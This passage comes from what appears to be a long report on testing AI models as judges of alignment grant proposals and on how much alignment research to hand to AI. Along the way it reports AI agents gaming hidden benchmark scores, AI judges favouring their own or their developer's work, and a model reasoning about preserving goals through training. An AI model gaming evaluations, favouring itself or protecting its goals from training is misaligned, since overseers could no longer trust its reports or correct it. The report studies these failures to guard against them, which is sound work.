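The funder could also reduce the advantage of polished writing. Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite all the research proposals in a similar style before their judges scored them. A funder that did this would have to let applicants check the rewritten version, because a small error in how it describes a method could lose someone a grant.

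### A preference for established work

A model's training data contains thousands of papers on popular topics and perhaps none on an approach invented last month. The model may therefore find the popular topics more plausible, whatever their merits. Training a judge on past winners would probably strengthen this bias. The bias could also reinforce itself over time, because funded projects produce the papers that later models learn from.

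There is little evidence that AI judges behave this way. Thorne and colleagues suspect that their model detected changes to funding calls because it had seen many calls in training, so anything unusual stood out. Such a model might also mark down unusual proposals, but they didn't test that. The models in TASTE gave novelty almost no weight in their overall preferences, which is consistent with the worry but doesn't prove it. *IdeaTaste* found that human reviewers rated AI-written research ideas below human ones for contribution and expected success, but writing ideas and judging them are different skills.

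By contrast, the system trained by Wen and colleagues showed no preference for older ideas. But their main test used only ideas from published papers, so it included few that reviewers had thought too strange to publish.

A more direct test would give the judge pairs of proposals that experts consider equally good, one on a crowded topic and one on a neglected topic. If the judge picked the crowded topic in 60 of 100 pairs, about two standard errors above an even split, that would be reason enough to look further. Another test is to describe the same project twice, once in the vocabulary of a well-known research programme and once in plain words. A higher score for the first version would suggest that the judge is rewarding the association with that programme.

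Alignment funders have particular reason to run these tests. Much of the field's literature is about models that are now obsolete, and an AI judge trained on it may undervalue work on problems that only the newest systems have.

### Why more readings don't remove a shared error

Averaging several readings reduces random errors but not the errors that the readings share, and a short calculation shows how much error remains.

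Suppose each reading's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two readings have a correlation of r. Adding up n errors gives a variance of n, plus r for each of the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

r + (1 − r) / n

If each reading has an error variance of 1 and one model's errors are correlated at 0.8, the average of ten readings has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82, which is a standard deviation of 0.91. With ten independent judges, the standard deviation would be 0.32.

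| Readings | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.4 | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

In the last column, ten readings are worth about 1.2 independent judges, and even a million readings couldn't get the error below 0.89.

The 0.8 is an illustration, but real attempts to get better judgments by using one model several times have had disappointing results. Thorne and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B play five reviewers, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, who ranked one another's reviews before a chair combined them. This panel caught no more flaws than a single reading, and its scores were no more consistent. Thelwall and colleagues had already averaged ten readings from Gemma to get the correlation of 0.26.

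Using different models should help more. When Leysen and colleagues' six reviewers rated the same papers, the rank correlations between models ranged from only 0.15 to 0.66. But different models still share some biases. All six models in the confidence experiment preferred confident writing, and all ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues gave higher scores to story selections labelled "own". Averaging such judges' scores would keep the bias and make it look like a consensus. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports another shared bias, among AI judges of other models' behaviour. Their ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

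Agreement between judges doesn't show how much error they share, because they may agree when both are right. To estimate shared error, a funder can subtract expert scores from each judge's scores and measure how strongly the differences correlate. The funder should use a separate group of experts for each judge, because any mistake made by a shared group would appear in both sets of differences and make the judges' errors look more alike than they are.

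Shared error becomes more serious when many funders use the same model. Suppose five funders each wrongly reject 30% of the best proposals at triage, roughly the rate for a judge as accurate as Gemma that cuts half the applications. If their errors are independent, one of the best proposals sent to all five has a 0.2% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the errors follow bell curves and correlate at 0.8, the chance is about 13%. If all five get identical verdicts from the same model, it is 30%.

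Researchers with unusual ideas currently depend on being able to try another funder, and alignment research doesn't have many. If funders all used the same model, its priorities could become those of the whole field. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 AI-written ICLR reviews with 9,000 human ones and found that the two sets emphasised different strengths and weaknesses. Funders could reduce the danger by telling each other which models they use and choosing different ones, or by having people read a random sample of the proposals that AI rejects.

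### A judge with a stake in the decision

Human reviewers normally step aside when they stand to gain or lose from a decision. An AI judge of alignment research might need a similar rule. A proposal could aim to show that the judge's developer has released an unsafe model, which would embarrass the company. Another could lead to stricter monitoring of future versions of the judge.

The more familiar problem is the developer's own interest in which research gets funded. The company trains the model, so it could influence how the model judges certain research, perhaps without meaning to. Using another company's model would help with proposals about one developer, but less with research that might lead to regulation of them all. Human experts have this problem too, since many of the best-qualified alignment researchers work for these companies.

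Much less is known about whether a model would act on a stake of its own. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the model occasionally reasoning about how its actions will shape later models. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour. Nobody had tried to elicit this, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

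In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from training that rewarded the model for working out how it would be scored. They warn that similar reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep those goals through training, and they urge developers who find such reasoning to disclose it.

This finding and the labelling experiment by Chae and colleagues give a funder reason to check AI judges for bias, because models can reason about their successors and can respond to being told that something is theirs. The finding doesn't show bias in funding judgments, since the model was not scoring grant proposals and reasoned this way only occasionally. The labelling experiment doesn't show self-interest either, because the judges had nothing to gain from a high score.

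The check could again use matched proposals. The funder would take a plan to look for dangerous behaviour in a model and write one version about a model from company A, the judge's developer, and another about a model from company B. Suppose the judge gives the A version 6.0 and the B version 6.5. The gap might be bias, or studying B's model might be more useful. So the funder would also ask a judge from a third company. If that judge gave 6.3 and 6.5, that would explain 0.2 points of the 0.5-point gap and leave 0.3 unexplained.

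The same method would work for proposals that might constrain the judge. One version could test a monitoring system on models like the judge and the other on unrelated software. If the difference between paired scores typically varies by about a point, it would take around 200 pairs to find a bias of 0.2 points, the size of the labelling effect. A model might also detect the test and behave differently, so finding no bias would be reassuring but not conclusive.

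Some proposals might get no score because a safety filter blocks the review. Google's filter blocked every review of three papers that Leysen and colleagues sent to Gemini 4 Argon, because of an image in each file, although two other Gemini models reviewed them without difficulty. Alignment proposals often discuss jailbreaks, deception and other things that safety filters screen for. A funder should count refusals and missing scores by topic, and have a person review those proposals instead of treating them as rejected.

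## How to test an AI judge before relying on it

Matched pairs of proposals can show that an AI judge is biased, but a judge with no obvious bias may still be unable to tell which projects will succeed. To test that, a funder has to compare the judge's verdicts with later outcomes. Tests on old proposals take days and cost very little, while tests on real grants take years, so it makes sense to start with old proposals and stop if the judge does badly.

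Take an imaginary alignment fund that receives 200 applications a year, sends each one to three reviewers and makes 20 grants.

### Choosing a yardstick

The fund has to decide what counts as a correct verdict. The table lists five options, with a rough guess at how long each takes.

| Yardstick | Delay after the grant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | None | Experts disagree, and may be wrong |
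| Replication by another team | 1 to 2 years | A finding can be true but useless |
| Adoption by AI laboratories | 1 to 4 years | Companies choose what is convenient and may not say what they use |
| Later expert verdict | 2 to 5 years | The answer depends on when the fund asks |
| Effect on risk | Decades, or never | Nobody can see what would have happened without the project |

The fund cares most about the effect on risk, but it can't measure that, so it needs a substitute. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, suggests checking a substitute by asking whether success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal. Replication often fails this check when used as the substitute. The team describes a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing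 "I should lie now". Other laboratories might replicate its results perfectly, and it would still miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

Expert preference is noisy. Before Baig and colleagues filtered their data, safety researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. If the researchers are equally good and make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time (0.62² + 0.38² is about 0.53). Even a perfect judge would then match a single researcher's choices only about 62% of the time, and the fund might dismiss it as mediocre.

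Testing a judge against short-term results has another drawback. A fund that checks only what people are using two years later would favour a judge that picks quick, practical projects. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The DeepMind team accepts that its preference for quick feedback might sacrifice some breakthroughs.

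### The changing reputation of sparse autoencoders

Later expert judgment is probably the best main yardstick for alignment research, but experts can change their minds more than once, as they have with sparse autoencoders.

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each list by adding up a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept a person could name, which would let them see what a model was representing at any moment.

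The DeepMind team and many other interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on this method. They measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations from a given number of features. The DeepMind team later admitted that it didn't know how to tell from this measure what the method could do.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team tried the method on the practical task of detecting users with harmful intentions, even when the users hid those intentions behind unfamiliar jailbreaks. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They had expected classifiers built on a few features to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the probe did better, with an almost perfect area under the ROC curve of about 0.999.

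Other groups had reported similar disappointments, so the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still thought they had some uses. For example, they had revealed that only the harmless examples in the team's data contained questions, which meant a classifier could have learned to look for question marks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported broadly similar results on a wider range of classification tasks. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues say they were misled by promising early results, which disappeared once they found a strong simple method for comparison. A fund that asked for a verdict before then would have recorded the work as a success.

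Experts also disagreed about what the negative results meant. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect dictionary of concepts might not beat a simple probe at this kind of task. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders than about whether interpretability helps with classification.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data created for the test. In the same month, Anthropic reported using sparse autoencoder features to examine the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. An AI judge that had recommended a sparse autoencoder grant in 2024 would have looked wrong if assessed by the first result, but right if assessed by whether the method was adopted.

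A newer method then took over some of this work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic used it in September to look for motives that Claude Mythos 5.1 hadn't stated. Kantamneni worked on both this system and the critical 2025 study, so the earlier research may have been useful partly because of what its researchers did next.

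Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, now question whether the field needed sparse autoencoders. The method assumes that a network mixes many concepts in each neuron. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that this assumption came from misreading early evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can directly describe and predict the behaviour of individual neurons in language models.

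In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted away from its broader, long-term goal of understanding models fully by breaking them into parts. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that how useful sparse autoencoders are depends on the task and on what researchers compare them with. In one test of getting a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 and a version using a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two versions changed different layers of the model, though, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

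The fund can allow for such reversals by asking experts to judge each project twice, perhaps two and five years after the grant. They should judge the project rather than the method it studied. A project that showed in 2024 that a simple probe worked better than sparse autoencoders would have saved other teams a lot of effort, so it should count as a success. Experts could also score separately whether the findings held up and whether anyone used them, since the history of sparse autoencoders shows that those answers can differ widely.

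### Backtesting on old proposals

In a backtest, the judge scores old proposals and the fund compares the scores with what happened next. This is quick, but fair only if the results came out after the model's training data ended. Few results qualify for the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, gives its knowledge cut-off as June 2026, so a fair backtest of that model in early December could use only about five months of results. An older model would allow a longer test, but the fund would then be testing a different judge.

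Telling the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after the date. It proposes breaking the model's reasoning into separate claims and checking when each one became known.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cut-off is another common check that doesn't work, because accuracy can drop even if the model hadn't memorised the earlier answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions that nobody could have answered until at least 30 days after the model's cut-off. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, although they couldn't have memorised any of the answers. Models know more about the period around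 their cut-off, and that knowledge gradually goes out of date.

Even a vague memory of a result can make a judge look much better than it is. If a model with no memory of the result would give a project a 40% chance of success, and the project succeeds, the squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a vaguely remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a share w of the way to the true outcome removes a share 1 − (1 − w)² of the squared error.

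Zhang and Stadie's solution is to add a control model whose training data ended before any of the results came out. Suppose the judge gets 70% of pairs right when the results came out before its training cut-off and 60% when they came out after it, while the control gets 58% and 55% on the same two sets. The control can't have memorised any of the results, so its three-point drop must come from the questions or from its knowledge going out of date. The judge dropped by ten points, so about seven of them come from memorisation, and without it the judge would get about 63% of the earlier set right. This works only if both models' accuracy would have dropped by the same amount without memorisation, which is less likely if the control is much weaker.

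Information about results can also leak into a test through the choice of cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Few people write about it afterwards, so someone creating test questions from later news will probably leave it out. A fund that backtests only on projects that led to papers would likewise leave out most of the failures. It should instead include every project it funded in a given period.

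Web searches can reveal later events even with a date limit. One search meant to return only older pages returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A judge that needs background reading should get it from a saved archive. The fund can also ask the judge what each project found, then report the judge's accuracy with and without the projects it recognises.

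The number of pairs the fund needs depends on how good the judge is. For a true accuracy of p, the number is:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| True pairwise accuracy | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Even if TASTE's 92 pairs were independent, they could reliably detect only an accuracy of about 64% or more.

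The imaginary fund could get the 194 pairs it needs to test agreement with its reviewers from two years of old applications, because its 200 applications a year make 100 pairs if each appears only once. Getting as many pairs to test against results would take nearly 20 years, because the fund makes only 20 grants a year, enough for ten pairs.

### Shadow mode

If the judge does well enough in the backtest, the fund can run it on live applications without letting its verdicts affect funding decisions. Nobody knows yet how those projects will turn out, so the judge can't have memorised the results. Before the reviewers meet, the fund should store the scores, the exact model version and the instructions somewhere staff can't read or edit them. Stanford Impact Labs let staff see its AI's reports before they settled the shortlist, so the final choices weren't independent of the AI.

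Scores out of 5 are hard to check later, so the fund should also ask the AI judge for specific forecasts, such as the chance that another research group will use the method within two years. The reviewers could make the same forecasts, so that the fund can compare them directly with the AI's.

One round of 200 applications is enough to measure how well the judge agrees with reviewers, but high agreement could just mean that the judge repeats what the fund already knows. The disagreements are more useful. The fund could pick the 20 largest, ask reviewers to write down why they think the judge is wrong, and reread those notes once the results are known.

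Hospitals have more experience with this kind of test. When they have software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, they often run it in the background before showing its warnings to doctors. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why this is a good idea. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model, made by the software company Epic, when University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of it on 27,697 patients in 2021. Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found only 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

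A judge's accuracy on conference papers may not hold for a fund's applicants, just as a developer's figures may not hold for a new group of patients. The Michigan researchers also checked how often the model flagged sepsis patients whom doctors had been slow to treat, which happened in only 7% of sepsis cases. A fund should similarly check whether the judge's scores predict results better than the reviewers' scores alone.

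Hospitals have a big advantage, though, because they treat thousands of patients and usually learn within days who developed sepsis, while an alignment fund has a few dozen projects and waits years to learn how they turned out.

### A trial with a lottery

Shadow mode can't show how well the judge would choose among projects that reviewers rejected. A partial lottery partly solves this problem. The fund could support its reviewers' top ten proposals, then choose the other ten grantees by lottery from the next 30 proposals. The judge would score all 40, but its scores wouldn't affect who gets funded.

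Three years later, assessors would read what each project produced. They shouldn't know the judge's scores or whether the project was chosen by the draw. If the judge is any good, its scores for the ten drawn projects should correlate with the assessors' verdicts.

The fund could instead give five of the ten places to the judge's favourites and draw the other five by lot. This sounds like a more direct test, but it needs more projects. If the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with results, its top five out of 30 would do about 0.39 standard deviations better than average. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 100 projects in each group, or 200 in all. Drawing all the places by lot and measuring the correlation takes only 114:

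n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation r of 0.26, z is 0.266, so the fund would need about 114 projects (n). In the British study, Gemma's scores had roughly this correlation with the average reviewer's. A judge's scores might correlate less with project results, especially among proposals close in quality. If the true correlation were 0.13, the fund would need about 460 projects.

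Noisy assessors further raise the number of projects needed. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the projects' true value, and the assessors agree with each other no better than British grant reviewers do. With three assessors per project, the fund could expect to see a correlation of only 0.18 and would need about 240 projects. With ten assessors, it would need about 150. Seven extra readings of a final report cost far less than another grant, so adding assessors is an easy way to shorten the trial.

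### How long a small fund would wait

Even with perfect assessors, the imaginary fund would need 12 annual rounds to pick 114 projects at random at ten a year. The last projects would start 11 years after the first and take three years to produce results, so the fund would wait 14 years for its answer, and by then the model it tested would be long out of date.

Including the ten projects that reviewers chose outright would cut this to eight years. But the fund would then mix two groups it selected in different ways, and strong projects might raise the correlation just because both the judge and the reviewers can spot them.

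Pooling results with other funders would help much more. If eight funds of the same size ran the same trial, they would draw 80 projects a year and have 160 after two rounds, with results by year four. Since one fund's projects might be better than another's, analysts should compare each project only with others from the same fund and round. That would raise the number needed from 114 to about 129, still well below 160.

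The funds would have to agree on one version of the judge, one set of instructions and one form for the later assessment. They would also have to share confidential proposals with an outside team, or each run the judge themselves and share only the scores. A larger funder could run the test alone. The Alignment Project made 60 grants in its first round, so it could reach 114 grants in two rounds of that size if it chose almost all of the recipients by lottery from the shortlist.

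Pooling can't shorten the three years each project takes. The funds could ask assessors for an early verdict after one year, but sparse autoencoders, which looked more promising early on than they did later, are a reason not to rely on it.

### Checking the judge's rejections

The lottery trial can't test triage. If the fund later lets the judge remove the weakest fifth of applications, it should send a random sample of the removed ones to full human review, mixed in with the others so that reviewers don't know which ones the judge rejected.

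Small samples can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the judge would reject 40 of 200 applications, and reviewers would fund 20 of the 200. The fund sends reviewers a random 20 of the 40 rejected applications, and they wouldn't fund any of them. The other 20 could still include four fundable proposals, because a random sample would miss all four about 5% of the time. A judge that rejected 40 applications at random would also reject about four fundable ones, so this result barely rules out a judge that is no better than chance.

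After three rounds, the fund would have checked 60 of 120 rejections, which would give it much stronger evidence. About six of those 60 proposals would be fundable if the rejections were random, compared with about three if the judge had a correlation of 0.26. In the first year, the fund should probably review all 40 rejections, which would save no work but quickly reveal a very bad judge.

Staff may also want to check rejected proposals that look unusual or come from neglected areas, but they should count these separately, because a sample chosen for seeming likely to contain errors can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

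### Testing again after each model update

A new version of a model can bring back a problem that seemed to have gone away. Anthropic tests whether its models judge a transcript of bad behaviour more leniently when they believe that Claude produced it. Opus 4.7 showed this bias, and later models didn't clearly show it until Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. The effect was only 0.1 points out of 10, but a funder that had tested Opus 5 and then upgraded to Mythos 5.1 would have had no reason to expect it.

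The fund should keep a private set of old proposals and test every new version of the AI judge on them before switching to it. Both versions judge the same pairs of proposals, so only the pairs on which they disagree help show which is better. If they disagree on 40 pairs, the new version must be right on at least 27 for the improvement to be statistically significant. The fund should also repeat the bias tests, and run all of these tests again whenever the judge's instructions change.

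Model updates cause a deeper problem for the lottery trial, because a model that does well in year four may no longer be available. The fund can't simply run the latest model on the same projects, since its training data may include their results. The fund could instead use a model with freely downloadable weights, which it can keep for as long as it likes. It could also have several models score every proposal in shadow mode, which costs very little, and check four years later whether the more capable models had predicted results better. If they had, the fund would have some reason to trust their successors.

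### Deciding in advance what would end the trial

A fund that has spent years on a judge will be tempted to look for some measure on which the judge did well. If the judge is useless and the fund tries five unrelated measures, there is about a 12% chance that at least one shows a significant positive result. The fund should therefore choose its main measure and write down its limits before the judge scores the first proposal. The imaginary fund and its partners might set limits like these.

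| Test | Result needed to continue | Result that ends the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest on 194 pairs | At least 111 correct (57%) | 110 or fewer correct |
| Shadow mode, one round of 200 | Scores for at least 190 proposals, and no serious bias | More missing scores, or a bias that the fund can't fix |
| Rejections, 60 checked over three rounds | No more than three fundable proposals | Four or more fundable proposals, which ends triage |
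| Lottery trial, 114 projects | Correlation above 0.18 | Correlation below 0.08 |

Under these limits, a good judge with a true accuracy of 60% would fail the backtest about one time in five. A fund that is more concerned about rejecting a good judge than about wasting time on a bad one could use more pairs.

In the lottery trial, a correlation above 0.18 would be significantly better than zero, and one below 0.08 would rule out a true value of 0.26. A result in between would establish neither, and the fund would have to choose between stopping and drawing more projects. For exploratory research that hasn't yet produced anything testable, DeepMind's interpretability team recommends setting a time limit in advance and extending it no more than once.

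## How much of a safety research agenda to hand over

Passing all of these tests would justify giving an AI judge some say in which proposals a fund supports. Deciding what research the fund should ask for is a bigger job, and alignment researchers disagree about whether AI should ever do it. Some think safety research will fall too far behind to catch up unless AI does much of it. Others think AI could lead the field into a mistake that nobody notices in time.

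### The case for handing over more

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), they wanted to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

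The main argument for such plans is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. If making those systems safe still depends on a few slow human researchers, they will probably run out of time. Carlsmith thinks companies and governments should be ready to slow AI development instead, but doubts they would manage a long pause.

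Capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, may be easier to automate than alignment research because its results are easier to score. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader pointed out that companies can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue, while they have to rely on fallible human judgment to evaluate alignment work. The reader thought this gap might remain however much effort went into automating alignment. If so, handing over safety research is both more urgent and more likely to fail.

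In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the 2026 Anthropic study of the performance-gap problem, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. They want AI to take over well-specified problems so that researchers can spend more time on vague, risky ideas that need human judgment. That is a good reason to automate experiments, but it rests on the assumption that people will keep choosing the agenda.

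Human judgment isn't a very high standard, though. The safety researchers recruited by Baig and colleagues agreed with each other barely more often than chance, but they did much better than every model on clear cases.

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside. A small fund running a lottery trial by itself might need 14 years to finish it, and by then AI may have been doing most capabilities research for a decade.

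### What automated researchers have managed so far

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, the agents proposed ways to retrain a small model and tried to improve its scores on three to five public benchmarks. A further benchmark hidden from the agents tested whether the improvement was real.

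For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours developing their own ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted one, typically within a working day. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could pick the best of about 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

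Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed people to choose a direction. The results were about equally good whether the agents started from a human researcher's idea (30 runs) or chose their own (another 30). But people had already chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, and every team began with a survey of existing research. The agents chose how to reach a goal but did not have to decide which goals were worth reaching, as people setting a research agenda do.

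Human direction did help in the earlier study. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, loosely described direction. These agents improved faster and got better final results than nine agents that chose their own directions and soon converged on a few approaches.

In the newer study, 98% of the proposed methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, but scores kept rising, so the crowding did no obvious harm. Crowding would be a much bigger problem for an alignment fund, because nobody knows which approach will work on future systems. Wen and colleagues say it is debatable whether good results require taste "or just diversity". If diversity is enough, a fund could get it by using a lottery.

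The experiment closest to OpenAI's original plan had one model help align a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

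People also chose the audit for that experiment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 454* (2026) that the only meaningful human role in the performance-gap study was proposing directions. He thinks the real question is when machines will be able to do that well.

### Why a wrong agenda can be worse than a wasted grant

A fund that backs a weak project loses only one grant, but if it picks the wrong agenda, many projects can share the same mistake and their results may seem to confirm each other.

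Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain how this could happen even if the AI isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They imagine a company that uses AI agents to study whether its next model is safe. The company combines the findings into an estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company releases the model and uses it to study the one after that.

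Mistakes in AI research will probably be harder to find than mistakes in human research, partly because developers train models by rewarding work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Models also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers rush, and agents may one day rely on arguments that no person can follow.

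Much of this is prediction. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and human researchers also learn to write what reviewers like. But there is already some evidence of unexpected behaviour. In the performance-gap study, agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching their score. None of the researchers had anticipated how the agents would cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

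Shared assumptions are a particular problem for anyone choosing an agenda. Suppose a company initially thinks its new model is as likely to be scheming as not. It runs ten experiments, each with a 50% chance of exposing a scheming model and no chance of a false alarm, and all ten find nothing. If the experiments are independent, a scheming model would go undetected in all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

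Now suppose all ten experiments rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, none of the experiments could have exposed a scheming model. A scheming model would then pass all ten about 20% of the time (0.2 + 0.8/1,024), and the chance that this model is scheming is 0.2/1.2, or 17%.

An eleventh experiment based on the same theory would leave the probability that the model is scheming at 17%. An experiment that didn't depend on the theory, with the same 50% chance of exposing a scheming model, would lower it to 9% if it found nothing. An AI judge that scored proposals one at a time could easily prefer the eleventh experiment, since the first ten had all seemed to go well. A human panel could make the same mistake.

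Mistakes can also compound. People currently choose most of the measures that agents try to improve, such as the performance gap. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent their own eventually, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that used it. An AI judge might make this worse by favouring AI-written plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point higher than human-written ones, while human reviewers showed no such preference.

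A company that releases a dangerous model because of a wrong safety estimate may not get another chance. Science usually has time to correct its mistakes, as when physicists gave up the luminiferous aether after experiments and a better theory left no need for it. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with capabilities research, where a mistake might ruin a training run but the team can try again.

People may also relax too early. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI might seem to go well at first, and that early success could leave little margin for error if something suddenly failed.

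### Which kinds of research to hand over

Carlsmith thinks people should try very hard to automate alignment research, but his optimism depends on how the work can be evaluated. He is most optimistic about work whose success can be measured with a number, and fairly optimistic about work that experiments can check. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include overall safety strategies, so choosing a research agenda probably counts as conceptual research too.

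He would automate experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking everything else. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, could use the model to reproduce them. If a way of checking the model's work succeeded there, researchers would have some reason to try it on alignment strategy.

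Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments but are less confident that the skill will carry over. A developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but if those tests don't really measure honesty, the model may learn the wrong thing. They also point out that current methods for breaking a hard judgment into easier ones don't include a way to recombine the easier judgments when they share assumptions.

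Carlsmith distinguishes between AI doing alignment research as well as the best people and a "hand-off", in which people no longer contribute to the research's safety or quality. He thinks the first could happen without the second, with people watching the work and stepping in when they see a problem. It is unclear whether people could recognize those problems.

Even measuring AI's research taste is disputed, because some worry that tests like TASTE also help companies build more capable models. The TASTE team doubted that the skill would carry over easily to capabilities research. It also replied that companies will build tests of taste in research with measurable results anyway, since those are easier to make, and it expected its method for collecting expert opinions to be used more by safety researchers than by capabilities researchers.

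That is a reasonable defence of a small test that the team shares only with safety researchers who ask for it. It would be a weaker defence of the much bigger test a funder needs, which a company could also use to train a model.

### Who should answer for the choice

One argument for keeping people in charge doesn't depend on how accurate AI is. Sikimić (2025) argues in *Fair or Flawed?* that fully automating grant review is undesirable because science needs diversity, exploration and intellectual inclusion, and because experts have to keep updating what they value in research. She would let AI assist reviewers, who could overrule it when they saw fit.

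Even a model that predicted research results perfectly couldn't determine by prediction alone which research to fund. This is especially important for alignment, because a fund that chooses between preventing a rare catastrophe and reducing a common, smaller harm is partly deciding which risks people should live with.

*Breaking the gatekeepers*, an essay in favour of using AI in science funding, replies that human panels have biases too. Funders could explicitly correct a model for known biases, which is hard to do with people. But the essay also argues that AI should rebalance peer review rather than replace it, so it disagrees with Sikimić mostly about how much help reviewers need.

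To check whether reviewers use their right to overrule the AI, a funder could mix a few deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject.

### What would change each side's mind

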